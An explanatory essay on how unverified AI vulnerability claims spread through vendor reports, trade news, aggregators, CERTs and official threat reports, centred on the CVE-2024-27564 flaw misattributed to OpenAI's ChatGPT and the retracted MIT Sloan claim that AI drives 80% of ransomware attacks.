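# How security news spreads unverified claims about AI vulnerabilities

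## How a security company's report becomes news

Companies that sell firewalls, antivirus software and monitoring services employ researchers to study attacks and look for flaws in software. The companies publish the findings, many of which now concern AI, partly to warn the public and partly to advertise. Specialised news sites cover these findings daily, other sites copy the coverage, and government agencies pass some of it on. Occasionally, a figure from a company blog appears in an official report.

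An AI vulnerability claim is a public statement that an AI product has a security flaw, that attackers use AI, or that AI has found flaws in other software. For example, the security firm Veriti reported attacks on a flaw in "OpenAI's ChatGPT infrastructure" in its March 2025 blog post, *OpenAI Under Attack*. Another much-repeated claim is that AI is behind 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. O'Flaherty (2026) reported in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that AI-assisted research is pushing the number of newly catalogued flaws to new highs.

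### From research to official report

A report starts with data the company already holds. Its products record events on customers' networks, and a researcher searches those records for a pattern, takes apart a captured piece of malicious software, or probes a product for security holes. The result is a vendor report, which is research that a seller of security products or AI models publishes itself, usually with a press release. Colleagues may review it, but outsiders normally don't, so it can be published with basic details missing. For example, Veriti reported in its post that 35% of "organizations analyzed" had misconfigured defences, but didn't state how many organisations it analysed or how it chose them.

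Marketing staff reduce the report to a headline, a couple of numbers and a quotation, and send that to reporters. This summary rarely includes any method the report described. Some outlets get the material early, often under an embargo (a promise not to publish before a set time). Hackread's *Hackers Exploit ChatGPT with CVE-2024-27564, 10k+ Attacks in a Week*, for instance, describes Veriti's research as "shared with Hackread.com". Hackread added a statement from OpenAI after publishing the story. An embargo can give a reporter time to call someone who disagrees, but it also leads several outlets to publish at once, which readers may mistake for confirmation.

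A security company's claims are most likely to be checked when a trade reporter covers them, because the reporter can call the company whose product is supposedly flawed and look up the official record. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Tool Vulnerability Exploited Against US Government Organizations* reports that a Chinese developer, not OpenAI, made the affected program, a fact missing from Veriti's post. Other outlets only make the story more alarming. The security news site GBHackers opened its version with "a critical cybersecurity alert", although the flaw's official rating is medium. News that consists largely of press releases or other outlets' copy, with little or no original reporting, is called churnalism. Outlets have an incentive to skip the checking because the first to publish collects the search traffic, and a round of phone calls can take an afternoon.

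Newsletters then run briefs of a few paragraphs, several a day. Their writers often work from the trade story rather than the research, so the briefs also lack any detail the reporter left out. SC Media's *US primarily targeted by attacks leveraging ChatGPT vulnerability* credits SecurityWeek in its opening words and reports that misconfigured systems had exposed "almost a third of organizations". The actual figure was 35 per cent, which is more than a third. More importantly, the brief omits the word "analyzed", so a share of one firm's sample reads as a share of all organisations. ChannelE2E ran nearly the same brief under the title *US Primarily Targeted By Attacks Leveraging ChatGPT Vulnerability*.

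Syndication means republishing the same text on several sites, by agreement or by automatic feed. Security Boulevard republished Veriti's post in full, with a footer naming the Security Bloggers Network as the channel. This kind of syndication puts the text under another site's name without adding to it or checking it. An aggregator is a site or service that collects, summarises or reposts other outlets' stories, often by machine. One aggregator, allinfosecnews, works from a long list of RSS feeds, the files that websites use to announce new posts to other programs. The list includes the blogs of security vendors such as Avast and AhnLab alongside news outlets such as BankInfoSecurity. Publishing another page costs an aggregator almost nothing, so it gains from volume as much as from speed.

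Some aggregators now use language models to write summaries, and readers often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the text. Either can omit details from the source or add new ones. CipherWatch's *NIST Halts NVD Enrichment for Lowest-Priority CVEs as Submission Volume Surges 263%* (2026) dates the announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to 27 April and gives an estimate that the change would affect 30–40% of new entries. NIST's release (2026) is dated 15 April and contains no such estimate.

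National computer emergency response teams are next to pass on the report. Most governments have one to relay warnings to companies and public bodies, and a team that warns late can expect blame. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) names the right product, which such a team can check, but also repeats Veriti's numbers. It gives the 35% as a share of "affected organizations", the third denominator used for that figure.

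The claim reaches official reports last, in annual threat assessments, parliamentary briefings and strategy papers. Analysts have months to write these, while a reporter has hours, but by then the claim has already been cited in several places. An analyst who searches for Veriti's figure will find a company post, trade stories, two briefs and a government alert, all of which trace back to one observer. This is circular sourcing, in which a claim seems to have several sources but has only one.

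### The official catalogue

Many vendor reports cite a CVE record, the public entry for one software vulnerability, numbered in the form CVE-year-number. The CVE programme began in 1999. The non-profit MITRE runs it with sponsorship from the US government, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A CVE number makes a claim look official, even though it takes little to get one.

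Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. Many are software makers covering their own products; others are research firms, national response teams or companies that pay rewards for bug reports. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the authority with the closest connection to the product, often its maker, the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public, that authority has 72 hours to respond before the decision moves up the hierarchy. To assign a number, an authority needs "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. If it still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should "err on the side of assignment", so that people have a common label for what they are arguing about. After making the number public, it must publish the record within 72 hours.

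If a product's maker has no numbering authority, anyone can apply to MITRE for a CVE number. The applicant has to identify the affected product, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and not a duplicate. MITRE assesses the evidence "to the extent practical" before publishing the record. Disputes more often arise after publication, and they can lead to the record being tagged "disputed" or rejected. An authorised organisation can therefore assign a CVE number to a report it finds plausible even if no independent laboratory has reproduced the flaw.

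A new record normally also appears within about an hour in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that staff may "enrich" the record by labeling its references, classifying the underlying weakness, adding a severity score if it lacks one, and listing the affected products in a form that scanning software can read. A second staff member checks the work. But the staff use only public material, including what they find by searching the internet, so for an obscure flaw they may be reading the same vendor post as everyone else.

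NIST no longer tries to do even that for every record. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen 263% since 2020 and it could not keep up. Since April 2026 it has given priority to software that the federal government uses, to certain critical software, and to flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which it aims to enrich within one business day. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. O'Flaherty gave a forecast of 96,000 new records for 2026, but Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. MITRE blames the year's difficulties largely on "expanded AI capabilities".

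### What the scores measure

Two numbers often accompany a CVE record into the news, and both come from FIRST, an international non-profit association of security teams.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker could use the flaw (over the internet or only at the machine, with or without a victim's click) with how much this would harm the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assesses only the base metrics, which leave out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much a given organisation depends on the software. Where details are missing, its staff assume the worst. A flaw announced with no details gets a 10.0, so a vague announcement can score higher than a well-documented one.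 Trained people also disagree about the inputs. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites a survey of 196 professional users whose ratings differed from one another's and from their own earlier ratings of the same flaws.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a daily statistical estimate of the probability that someone, somewhere, will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CMS's *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), a guide from the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid, describes a scan of a test application that found two flaws with the same near-maximum CVSS severity score of 9.8. Their EPSS scores were about 1% and 0.08%.

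EPSS doesn't account for the damage an attack would do or the defences of any particular network. Its sensors mostly detect attacks that arrive over a network, and Risk Based Prioritization's *Applying EPSS to your environment* describes an Apple flaw whose score stayed near zero even as CISA warned of active exploitation. EPSS also gives a percentile, but CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* explains that this only ranks a flaw against other flaws. Since most flaws score below 1%, a flaw with a high percentile can still have a small probability of being exploited.

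People in the security industry confuse CVSS with EPSS. Veriti's post cited the flaw's "low EPSS rating" as proof that "severity scores don't dictate actual risk", but EPSS does not score severity. Neither score can show whether a reported attack took place. The CVE record that Veriti cited has a CVSS score of 5.8 and a CISA note from March 2024 that reads "poc", for proof of concept, meaning that code shows an attack is possible but there is no sign of its use against victims. The note is too old to support or refute a report of attacks a year later.

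### Why outsiders often cannot check

Outsiders need the underlying data to test a vendor's figure, and those data usually belong to customers. A bank that lets a security firm monitor its network does not expect the firm to publish the bank's firewall settings. The firm may also have samples of malicious software that nobody else has, and may withhold them to protect a victim or avoid alerting the attackers. These are often good reasons to withhold data, but they also keep outsiders from checking whether the firm counted carefully. Even an honest count covers the firm's own customers, who are not a random sample.

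Indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as file fingerprints or internet addresses, help with part of the problem because others can look for them in their own records. Veriti published a list of 14 attacking addresses, and a network administrator could search for them to find out whether the same machines had tried to connect to their network. But that search couldn't test the 35% figure, which describes how Veriti's unnamed organisations had set up their defences.

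Organizations with nothing to sell can also withhold this sort of information. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) note that FIRST publishes the general method and daily scores for EPSS, but not the data or the model behind them. Outsiders can still test the scores against later events. Koscinski and colleagues did this and found that fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they tracked had ever passed a 50% EPSS probability before CISA listed them. Most vendor figures can't be tested this way because they appear only once, with nothing to check them against.

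### Four meanings of "unverified"

A claim can go unverified in quite different ways, and the remedies differ too.

A reported flaw may be false. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from a single online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. Someone who tries to reproduce an invented flaw will find that it doesn't exist.

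A claim may be misattributed, meaning that it describes something real but names the wrong product, culprit or cause. 10alert's *ChatGPT SSRF Vulnerability* places the flaw Veriti reported "in ChatGPT". The flaw exists, and attackers may well have tried to exploit it, but it was in somebody else's code. Reading the CVE record would expose this mistake, but reproducing the flaw would not.

A claim may be unsupported, like the 35% figure, which came without the sample size and method that would give readers reason to believe it. Nobody has shown the figure to be wrong, but repeating it doesn't supply the missing information.

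A claim may also be true but impossible to check at the time. Software makers routinely announce a flaw but withhold the details, for example until customers have installed the fix. A sceptic who dismissed every such announcement would often be wrong. On the day of publication, such a claim can look exactly like an unsupported one, and people can tell them apart only when later evidence appears.

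### The case for repeating a warning quickly

Defenders can't always wait for that evidence. Attackers who have a working method use it at once, and the company whose sensors first detect them may be the only one that has seen the attack. FIRST accepts this for its own product, EPSS, telling users that evidence of exploitation "should supersede anything EPSS has to say", in a passage quoted in Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS*.

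In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) took 38,368 flaws from 2025 and imagined a security team with time to examine only 5% of them, chosen by score 30 days after each flaw's publication. Over the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The team would have caught 16 of the 40 by following EPSS and 5 by following CVSS. It would have missed 21 with either score. In a smaller batch from early 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, and both again missed more than half. In these tests, a team that relied on the scores alone and ignored vendors' reports of live attacks would have missed most of the flaws that CISA added. FIRST has since released a new version of EPSS, which the tests do not cover.

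A false alarm also often does little harm. An administrator who blocks 14 addresses because Veriti listed them loses a few minutes if Veriti is wrong. For that reader, ThaiCERT was right to send its alert promptly, even with an unchecked percentage. A civil servant who spends months drafting a threat assessment has time to write to Veriti and ask how many organisations make up the 35%.

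## The "ChatGPT vulnerability" that was not in ChatGPT

In March 2025 Veriti reported that attackers were exploiting CVE-2024-27564 in "OpenAI's ChatGPT infrastructure". Veriti was right that attackers were trying to use the flaw, since two other organisations' sensors had picked up similar attempts before the report came out. But the flaw was in a different program, also called ChatGPT, by an independent developer. News sites and hospital associations repeated the mistake within days, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency published it that October. Most of these repetitions are still online, and the CVE record has a dated change history, so readers can see fairly precisely who got what wrong and when.

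### The flaw and the name

A developer who goes by dirk1983 wrote a small web program for chatting with OpenAI's model. OpenAI had no part in the program, which the developer published as "chatgpt" on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anyone could download the code and run it on their own server.

One of the program's files, pictureproxy.php, fetches pictures by having the server download whatever is at the web address a visitor's browser sends. According to the original disclosure, quoted in *ChatGPT SSRF bug quickly becomes a favorite attack vector* (Paganini, 2025), the file doesn't properly check that address. An attacker can therefore, without logging in, enter an address that only the server can reach, such as an administration page inside the company's network. The company's firewall would block that request from an outsider but may allow it from the company's own server.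 Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, or SSRF.

The attacker can also try to make the server return a file from its own disk. CrowdSec, a company that pools attack data from its users' servers, describes such attempts on its page *dirk1983/chatgpt*. They contain an address beginning with "file://".

This could be serious for an organisation that had installed dirk1983's program. A program like this normally needs a key to an OpenAI account, and an attacker who can read the server's files might find it. But an organisation whose staff only used ChatGPT on OpenAI's website had nothing to fix.

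The confusion goes back to the CVE record. CVEFeed's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), which logs changes to the entry, shows that the first description, dated 5 March 2024, placed the flaw in "pictureproxy.php of ChatGPT commit f9f4bbc". A commit is a saved version of a program's source code. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's source code, so a programmer might have wondered how the record could cite a commit, but most readers would notice only the word "ChatGPT". The record still contained enough information to prevent the mistake. Its only link was to a page in dirk1983's GitHub account, and on 21 January 2025, seven weeks before Veriti's report, NIST staff added the affected product in machine-readable form, with dirk1983 as the vendor.

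Veriti also published a video of the attack, so its researchers presumably obtained the vulnerable program and ran it. It is hard to see how they could do that and still believe they were looking at OpenAI's infrastructure. Perhaps different people made the video and wrote the post. Hackread said it was asking Veriti for clarification, but its story contains no reply.

### Ten versions of the story

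The story took a few days to catch on. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Article* (2025) dates Veriti's report to 12 March. The earliest post in Intruder's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), a page that collects social media posts about the flaw, is from 15 March. Much of the coverage came on or just before 18 March, including GBHackers' *Hackers Exploit SSRF Vulnerability to Attack OpenAI’s ChatGPT Infrastructure* (2025). Later, the law firm Quarles told its clients in health care and finance about the story in *Warning! ChatGPT Exploit Used by Threat Actors in Cyber Attacks*.

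The table compares ten versions of the story. Outsiders can't see whether a reporter opened the CVE record, so the fourth column gives whatever evidence the text contains.

| Version | Date (2025) | Where it puts the flaw | Sign of a check against the CVE record | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veriti | 12 March | OpenAI's ChatGPT infrastructure | Gives the number and severity, but the wrong product | None in the syndicated text |
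| Security Boulevard's copy of Veriti | No date | Same text | Same text | None |
| GBHackers | By 18 March | OpenAI's ChatGPT infrastructure | None | None |
| Paganini, on Security Affairs | 18 March | ChatGPT; doesn't name OpenAI | Quotes the record's description | None |
| Hackread | By 18 March | OpenAI's ChatGPT infrastructure | None in the first version | Update on 21 March |
| SecurityWeek | By 18 March | At first ChatGPT, now a third-party tool | Current version names the file and the real product | Yes, without a notice |
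| SC Media brief | No date | ChatGPT; doesn't name OpenAI | None; credits SecurityWeek | None |
| SC Media brief on ChannelE2E | No date | ChatGPT; picture caption names OpenAI | None; credits SecurityWeek | None |
| ThaiCERT | 19 March | An open-source program separate from OpenAI's | Describes the right product | No notice, but perhaps a new title |
| Quarles | No date | ChatGPT; doesn't name OpenAI | Cites NIST's severity rating | None |

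Paganini's article in Security Affairs opened by placing the flaw in ChatGPT, even though it quoted evidence to the contrary. It quoted the CVE record and then the original disclosure, including the function that fetches the address. Both passages included the commit number. Quoting them didn't prevent the error because Paganini needed to ask who made the program.

SecurityWeek got this right, but only after publishing. Its first headline called the flaw a ChatGPT vulnerability, and the story's web address, linked in Tenable's *CVE-2024-27564*, still has that wording. The current headline adds the word "Tool", and the second paragraph explains that OpenAI didn't make the tool. SecurityWeek seems to have made the change quickly. In Intruder's collection, a post from 18 March shares the article as a story about OpenAI's infrastructure, but by 20 March another user was writing about "a ChatGPT-linked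 tool". The story has no notice of the change for earlier readers.

SC Media evidently wrote its brief from the first version of SecurityWeek's story. The brief still cites SecurityWeek for a "ChatGPT" vulnerability, although SecurityWeek's story now contradicts it. The brief also gets the attack backwards by saying that the attacker sends requests *to* ChatGPT. SecurityWeek explains that an attacker can make the application send requests of the attacker's choosing. SC Media's "almost a third" seems to come from SecurityWeek, which had rounded Veriti's 35% to "roughly one-third". The copy of the brief on ChannelE2E omits the figure.

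After seeing the report, OpenAI told Hackread that the CVE entry concerned a 2023 GitHub repository unrelated to its systems, and that it had worked with the NVD to correct the entry. Hackread added this to the end of its story in a note dated 21 March and changed the opening. The aggregator CISO2CISO still has the first version, Ahmed's *Hackers Exploit ChatGPT with CVE-2024-27564, 10,000+ Attacks in a Week*, which reports a flaw in OpenAI's infrastructure as fact. Hackread's current version puts Veriti's phrase in quotation marks and adds that there is no evidence of a breach at OpenAI. However, the headline still says that hackers are exploiting ChatGPT, and readers learn that OpenAI disputes Veriti's account only after reading all of it.

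ThaiCERT's alert credits only Hackread, but it says a Chinese developer made the program, a detail that SecurityWeek mentions and Hackread doesn't. ThaiCERT's staff therefore probably read more than they cited. They may also have corrected the alert after publication, because its web address suggests an earlier title. The alert now identifies the right product. If the date on the page applies to the current text, it did so two days before Hackread's update.

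The corrections made little difference on social media. Intruder lists nine posts from 21 March or later, after MITRE had rewritten the CVE record, and only one of them, with 24 views, mentions a third-party tool. Another quotes the record's old description a day after MITRE replaced it. The most viewed post in the collection, with 3,556 views, is from 18 March and has the headline "Attackers Exploit OpenAI Vulnerability in the Wild". It links to one of the stories that Cyware's *Attackers Exploit OpenAI ChatGPT Vulnerability in the Wild* (2025) and other aggregators were sharing that day. These numbers are small, and Intruder's collection may well be incomplete, but it shows no sign that the correction reached as many people as the original claim.

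### What hospitals heard

The story spread especially widely in health care. On 18 March the American Hospital Association (2025) warned that attackers had used the flaw in more than 10,000 attempts, with health care among the top targets. The same day, Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP Green Daily Cyber Headlines* (2025), a bulletin from a group that health organisations use to share news of threats, led with Hackread's headline, changing only "Hackers" to "Threat Actors". A day later SDAHO, a South Dakota hospital body, passed on the association's warning in *Cyberthreat actors using ChatGPT exploit to attack health care* (2025).

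Veriti's post names finance and US government bodies as the main targets and doesn't mention health care, so an American hospital that checked it would not have learned whether hospitals were targets. SecurityWeek mentions health care firms, but only among targets outside the United States. Veriti may have told reporters more than it put in the post, so the association did not necessarily make a mistake.

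The warning's meaning changed as it spread. The American Hospital Association described attackers using a flaw in ChatGPT. Three days later the laboratory trade magazine MLO ran *ChatGPT being used to attack healthcare* (2025), and on 24 March the Missouri site had "Hackers Use ChatGPT to Target Healthcare". A reader of these headlines would think that criminals were using the chatbot to carry out attacks, which is a different claim. HealthExec's *ChatGPT exploit could cause data breaches in healthcare, experts warn* added that attackers could get at the health data people enter into the AI system. That might be possible on a server running dirk1983's program, depending on what it stored, but the flaw didn't affect OpenAI's own service or endanger the data hospitals had entered there.

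Scott Gee, the association's deputy adviser for cybersecurity, recommended that hospitals improve their patch management, and pointed out that the flaw was a year old and that attack code had been public for some time. This is sound general advice, but a hospital can't patch ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's servers. It could only search its own servers for pictureproxy.php, and a warning about ChatGPT gave it no reason to. PYMNTS's *Hackers Could Use ChatGPT Bug to Access Consumer Data and Apps* similarly advised businesses to monitor staff use of ChatGPT, update any software that connects to it, and train employees in the risks of generative AI.

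The misattribution to OpenAI weakens the argument that a hasty warning does little harm. Blocking the addresses Veriti listed took little effort and would have been worth doing no matter who made the program. But the people at risk were those who had installed dirk1983's code, and some of them may have read about a flaw at OpenAI and concluded that OpenAI would fix it.

Quarles's warning to clients cites both Veriti and the American Hospital Association, which makes it look better supported than most. But the association got its facts about the attacks from Veriti, so the sourcing is circular. Quarles also told clients that the flaw redirects users to malicious websites, when SSRF actually misdirects the server. Tech Newsday's *Exploited ChatGPT Vulnerability Poses Risks to Organizations* (2025), published on 18 March, makes the same error, so Quarles may have picked it up from the news coverage.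 The legal news site JD Supra then republished Quarles's text, including the error, as *Warning! ChatGPT Exploit Used by Threat Actors in Cyber Attacks*.

At least one retelling includes details that seem to have no source. Rescana's *Global Alert* says the flaw affects every version of ChatGPT released before a security patch in October 2023, when exploitation was supposedly discovered. No other account mentions such a patch, and customers don't install versions of ChatGPT anyway. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw was first reported in September 2023, which may be the origin of the story. An administrator who believed Rescana would conclude that the problem had ended long ago.

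### What the numbers could show

Veriti's most quoted number is 10,479 attack attempts from a single IP address. If they all occurred within one week, as Hackread reports, that is about one a minute, which an automatic scanner can easily do. Scanners typically send the same request to one server after another without knowing what is installed there. If a server doesn't have pictureproxy.php, the attempt fails, but a sensor that looks for the request still counts it. The number is therefore evidence that somebody was searching for the program, but it doesn't show that anyone found it. Veriti didn't report any successful break-ins or say how many of the targets had the program installed.

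Veriti's post is also unclear about who made the attempts. One bullet point attributes 10,479 attempts to one address, another attributes more than 10,000 in a week to "multiple attackers", and a list at the end has 14 addresses. These statements can all be true if one address made nearly all the attempts, but in that case the plural "hackers" is an exaggeration.

The post also doesn't identify the week. Hackread describes a Veriti graph that shows attacks rising in January and falling in February and March. If the week was in January, the attacks had already been declining for some time when Veriti reported them as ongoing.

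Besides lacking a sample size, the 35% figure doesn't show how many organisations attackers could break into. Veriti called organisations "unprotected" if their firewalls or intrusion prevention systems, which block known attack patterns, would have let the malicious request through. A bank that never installed dirk1983's program could be "unprotected" in this sense and in no danger from the request. Every organisation in the 35% may have been in that position. The figure could still help a customer find a gap in its blocking rules. SecurityWeek describes the 35% as a share of the *targeted* organisations, which makes it look much more like a count of endangered victims.

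The third number is the US share of the attacks. Hackread puts it at 33%, with Germany and Thailand at 7% each, so the United States was the largest single target in Veriti's data, but two thirds of the attacks were elsewhere. SecurityWeek reported that most of the attacks were on organisations in the US, and SC Media reported that most were on US government and financial bodies. Both are wrong if Hackread's percentages are right. Even the 33% is hard to interpret without knowing where Veriti's customers are. If a third of the networks it watches are American, an attacker who picked targets at random would produce the same figure.

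There is better evidence that the attacks were real. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, runs honeypots, which are decoy machines that record whatever attackers send them. According to the European vulnerability database GCVE (2024), Shadowserver's honeypots first recorded an attempt to exploit this flaw on 27 April 2024, about ten and a half months before Veriti's report. CrowdSec has seen attempts since 27 February 2025, the day it released a rule for detecting them, so it would have missed any before that. Neither source depends on Veriti, and both name the right program. They support the claim that attackers were interested in the flaw, but not that this interest was new.

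### Corrections and feedback in the databases

MITRE rewrote the CVE record early on 20 March 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024) now lists the affected product as "mm1.ltd source code", after the developer's website, and its description no longer contains the word "ChatGPT". A note warns that the name of the code repository might change "because it is misleading". The record also links to archived copies of the website and of pictureproxy.php, both saved in the 35 minutes before the update. Somebody evidently wanted to preserve the evidence in case dirk1983 renamed or deleted the original.

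This was a good correction, but not every database that had copied the old text picked it up. GCVE's copy of the NVD data has the new description in English and the old one in Spanish, so Spanish-speaking readers still read that the flaw is in "ChatGPT". *Unknown · Pictureproxy.Php · CVE-2024-27564*, an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, also gives the product as ChatGPT. It repeats the 10,000 attempts and the list of countries from the news, which an analyst might take for independent findings because they appear in a technical record. Tenable's entry has the corrected description, but lists the SecurityWeek and Hackread stories as references.

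The flaw's EPSS score, which estimates how likely attackers are to try it within 30 days, rose sharply that same week. Hive Pro's *CVE-2024-27564*, a security company's advisory, reports a rise from 1.67% to 55.36% and cites it as a reason for organisations to act. PYMNTS gives almost the same figures, dates the change on the website CVEDetails to 20 March, and calls the new score "much more concerning". An increase in attacks is only one possible cause of this thirty-three-fold rise.

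There is little sign that attacks increased in March. Veriti's graph, as Hackread describes it, was going down. CrowdSec describes the activity as steady from week to week, although its page doesn't make clear which weeks it means. Shadowserver's first sighting was almost a year earlier.

A more likely cause is that the EPSS model had just changed. Jacobs (2025) announced the new version in *Introducing EPSS Version 4* on 17 March, three days before the date PYMNTS gives. Other scores also changed that day. For example, cvelogic's *CVE-2024-0664* tracks an unrelated flaw whose score had stayed at 0.04% since January 2024 and rose to 0.25%. That increase is consistent with a general recalculation, but it is too small to prove that the new model could raise a score by more than 50 points.

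Publicity may also have raised the score. Empirical Security's full announcement, *Introducing EPSS v4*, lists the model's new inputs, including web mentions from hundreds of sources that discuss vulnerabilities. So the model began counting news coverage in the same week that this flaw was widely reported. If the coverage raised the score, PYMNTS and Hive Pro were reporting an effect of earlier stories as new evidence of danger. The new version also added attack data from malicious software and from security programs on individual computers, so it may simply have counted old attacks that the previous version had missed.

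The public evidence isn't enough to separate these causes completely, because FIRST doesn't publish the model. But the score was still 40.6% in October 2026, according to GCVE, long after the news coverage had faded. Brief publicity wouldn't explain that unless the model keeps counting old articles. The new model, with its wider attack data, is the best explanation for most of the jump. A daily history of the score would help to test this by showing whether it leapt on 17 March, which would suggest the model was the cause, or climbed over the following days, which would suggest the coverage was.

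GCVE also lists the flaw as exploited, based on two reports. One is from Shadowserver, whose decoys recorded a single connection on 5 September 2026. An attempt on a decoy is evidence of an attacker's intentions, but it has no victim. The other report, from June 2026, claims successful exploitation, citing a "public report" that GCVE doesn't identify. If that is one of the March 2025 news stories, GCVE's listing would be repeating the news coverage, not independently confirming it. CISA had not added the flaw to its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities when GCVE last updated the Shadowserver entry, in September 2026.

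OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, has withdrawn its entry. OSV's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024) gives a withdrawal date of 4 May 2026 but no explanation. MITRE's record is still in force and OSV's entry has the corrected description, so the withdrawal should not be read as an admission that the flaw was never real. The entry shows that OSV had converted it automatically from the CVE record and couldn't match the affected version, which NIST had listed as a date, to a range of versions in the code. OSV may have been clearing out entries with this defect, but that is a guess.

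### The EU's threat report

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025), publishes an annual review of cyber threats for people who set policy as well as people who run networks. The October 2025 edition wrongly places CVE-2024-27564 in OpenAI's system, in the text beside footnote 102. By then, MITRE's corrected record, SecurityWeek's corrected story and Hackread's update had all been public for more than six months. ENISA's January 2026 revision still contained the error.

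The error matters more in ENISA's report than in a news brief. An official reading the report would believe that attackers had been exploiting a vulnerability in ChatGPT that could affect everyone who uses it. In fact, someone had been scanning the internet for a little-known program with a confusing name. The official might then ask how well OpenAI secures its systems, and perhaps consider regulating it, when the relevant question is what software an organisation's staff have installed. That question would be much the same if the program had nothing to do with AI.

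ENISA could easily have caught the mistake by looking up the CVE number in MITRE's database. The search takes under a minute, and from 20 March 2025 the first line of the description showed that the vulnerability was not in ChatGPT.

### "Anthropic tech"

*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek story from November 2026, has a similar but milder problem. It reports on research by the security company Alt Security, which found dozens of flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic introduced this protocol in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Many companies build products on it, and the flaws were in those products. In one experiment, the researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services.

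Unlike Veriti, Newsweek got the facts right in the article. Matthews's first sentence places the flaws in software built on Anthropic's technology, and the article later notes that the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. The headline is harder to defend. "Anthropic tech" might be fair if the protocol's design had caused the flaws, but a mistake in Amazon's code is not a flaw in Anthropic's technology merely because Amazon followed an Anthropic standard. Alt Security told Newsweek that fixes were out for the five flaws it had made public, but that many of the dozens it had disclosed privately still had no fix. Until the details of the private ones come out, outsiders can't check most of the findings or establish which of those flaws, if any, trace back to the protocol. Meanwhile, an aggregator that repeats only the headline will tell its readers that Anthropic has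 a security problem.

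## The claim that 80% of ransomware attacks are driven by AI

The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper of 10 April 2025. Two researchers at MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it with two employees of Safe Security, which sells AI software for estimating a company's cyber risk. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) labelled certain ransomware groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups as an AI attack. They don't seem to have checked whether anyone used AI in those attacks. MIT took the paper down at the end of October 2025, after security researchers had ridiculed it, and promised a new version.

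### How eight labels became 80%

Siegel and colleagues started with 2,811 ransomware attacks and the names of the groups behind them. They labelled eight of the groups AI-enabled, and those eight had carried out 2,272 of the attacks, or 80.83%. The figure would therefore be the same whether the eight groups used AI in every attack or in only one.

Many ransomware groups rent their software to other criminals, who choose the victims and break in themselves. If just one of LockBit's customers had asked a chatbot to improve a phishing email, this method could have counted all 815 LockBit attacks as AI-driven.

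Everything depends on the labels, and the authors support each one with a single footnote.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source given for the label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page headed "Poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" |
| BlackBasta | 189 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Darktrace blog post about stopping a Cactus attack |
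| DragonForce | 84 | Halcyon notice about an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point report on "AI-powered ransomware" |

None of the CISA advisories mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025), an article for the security company Socket. The four groups whose classification depends on those advisories account for 1,707 attacks, three quarters of those counted as AI-driven. The source for Akira is a forecast about 2025, so it can't support a count for 2024. Only the source for FunkSec, the smallest of the eight groups, has a title that reports AI use by the group.

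The paper also gives conflicting numbers for BlackBasta and ALPHV. The text lists 189 attacks for BlackBasta and 155 for ALPHV, but the table beside it swaps them. A longer table later in the paper agrees with the text. The error doesn't affect the total, but it helps show which part of the paper a reporter copied.

That longer table lists the "top 10 AI-associated" ransomware groups, which are the original eight plus Play, with 340 attacks in 2024, and Medusa, with 199. The attacks by these ten groups add up to exactly 2,811, the paper's total for "recorded ransomware events", so that total seems to leave out every other group. Black Kite's *Ransomware Report 2026* (2026) counted 127 active groups at the end of the period it covers. Siegel and colleagues call Clop a "strong example" of AI-powered ransomware, but the table doesn't include it.

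Play and Medusa therefore carried out the 20% of attacks that supposedly didn't involve AI, but the paper calls both groups AI-associated eight pages later. Applying that label consistently would have attributed 100% of the ransomware attacks to AI. Labeling the groups differently gives very different percentages from the same data.

| Groups that get the label | Attacks | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
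| All ten in the longer table | 2,811 | 100% |
| The eight behind the headline | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| Those eight without LockBit | 1,457 | 51.8% |
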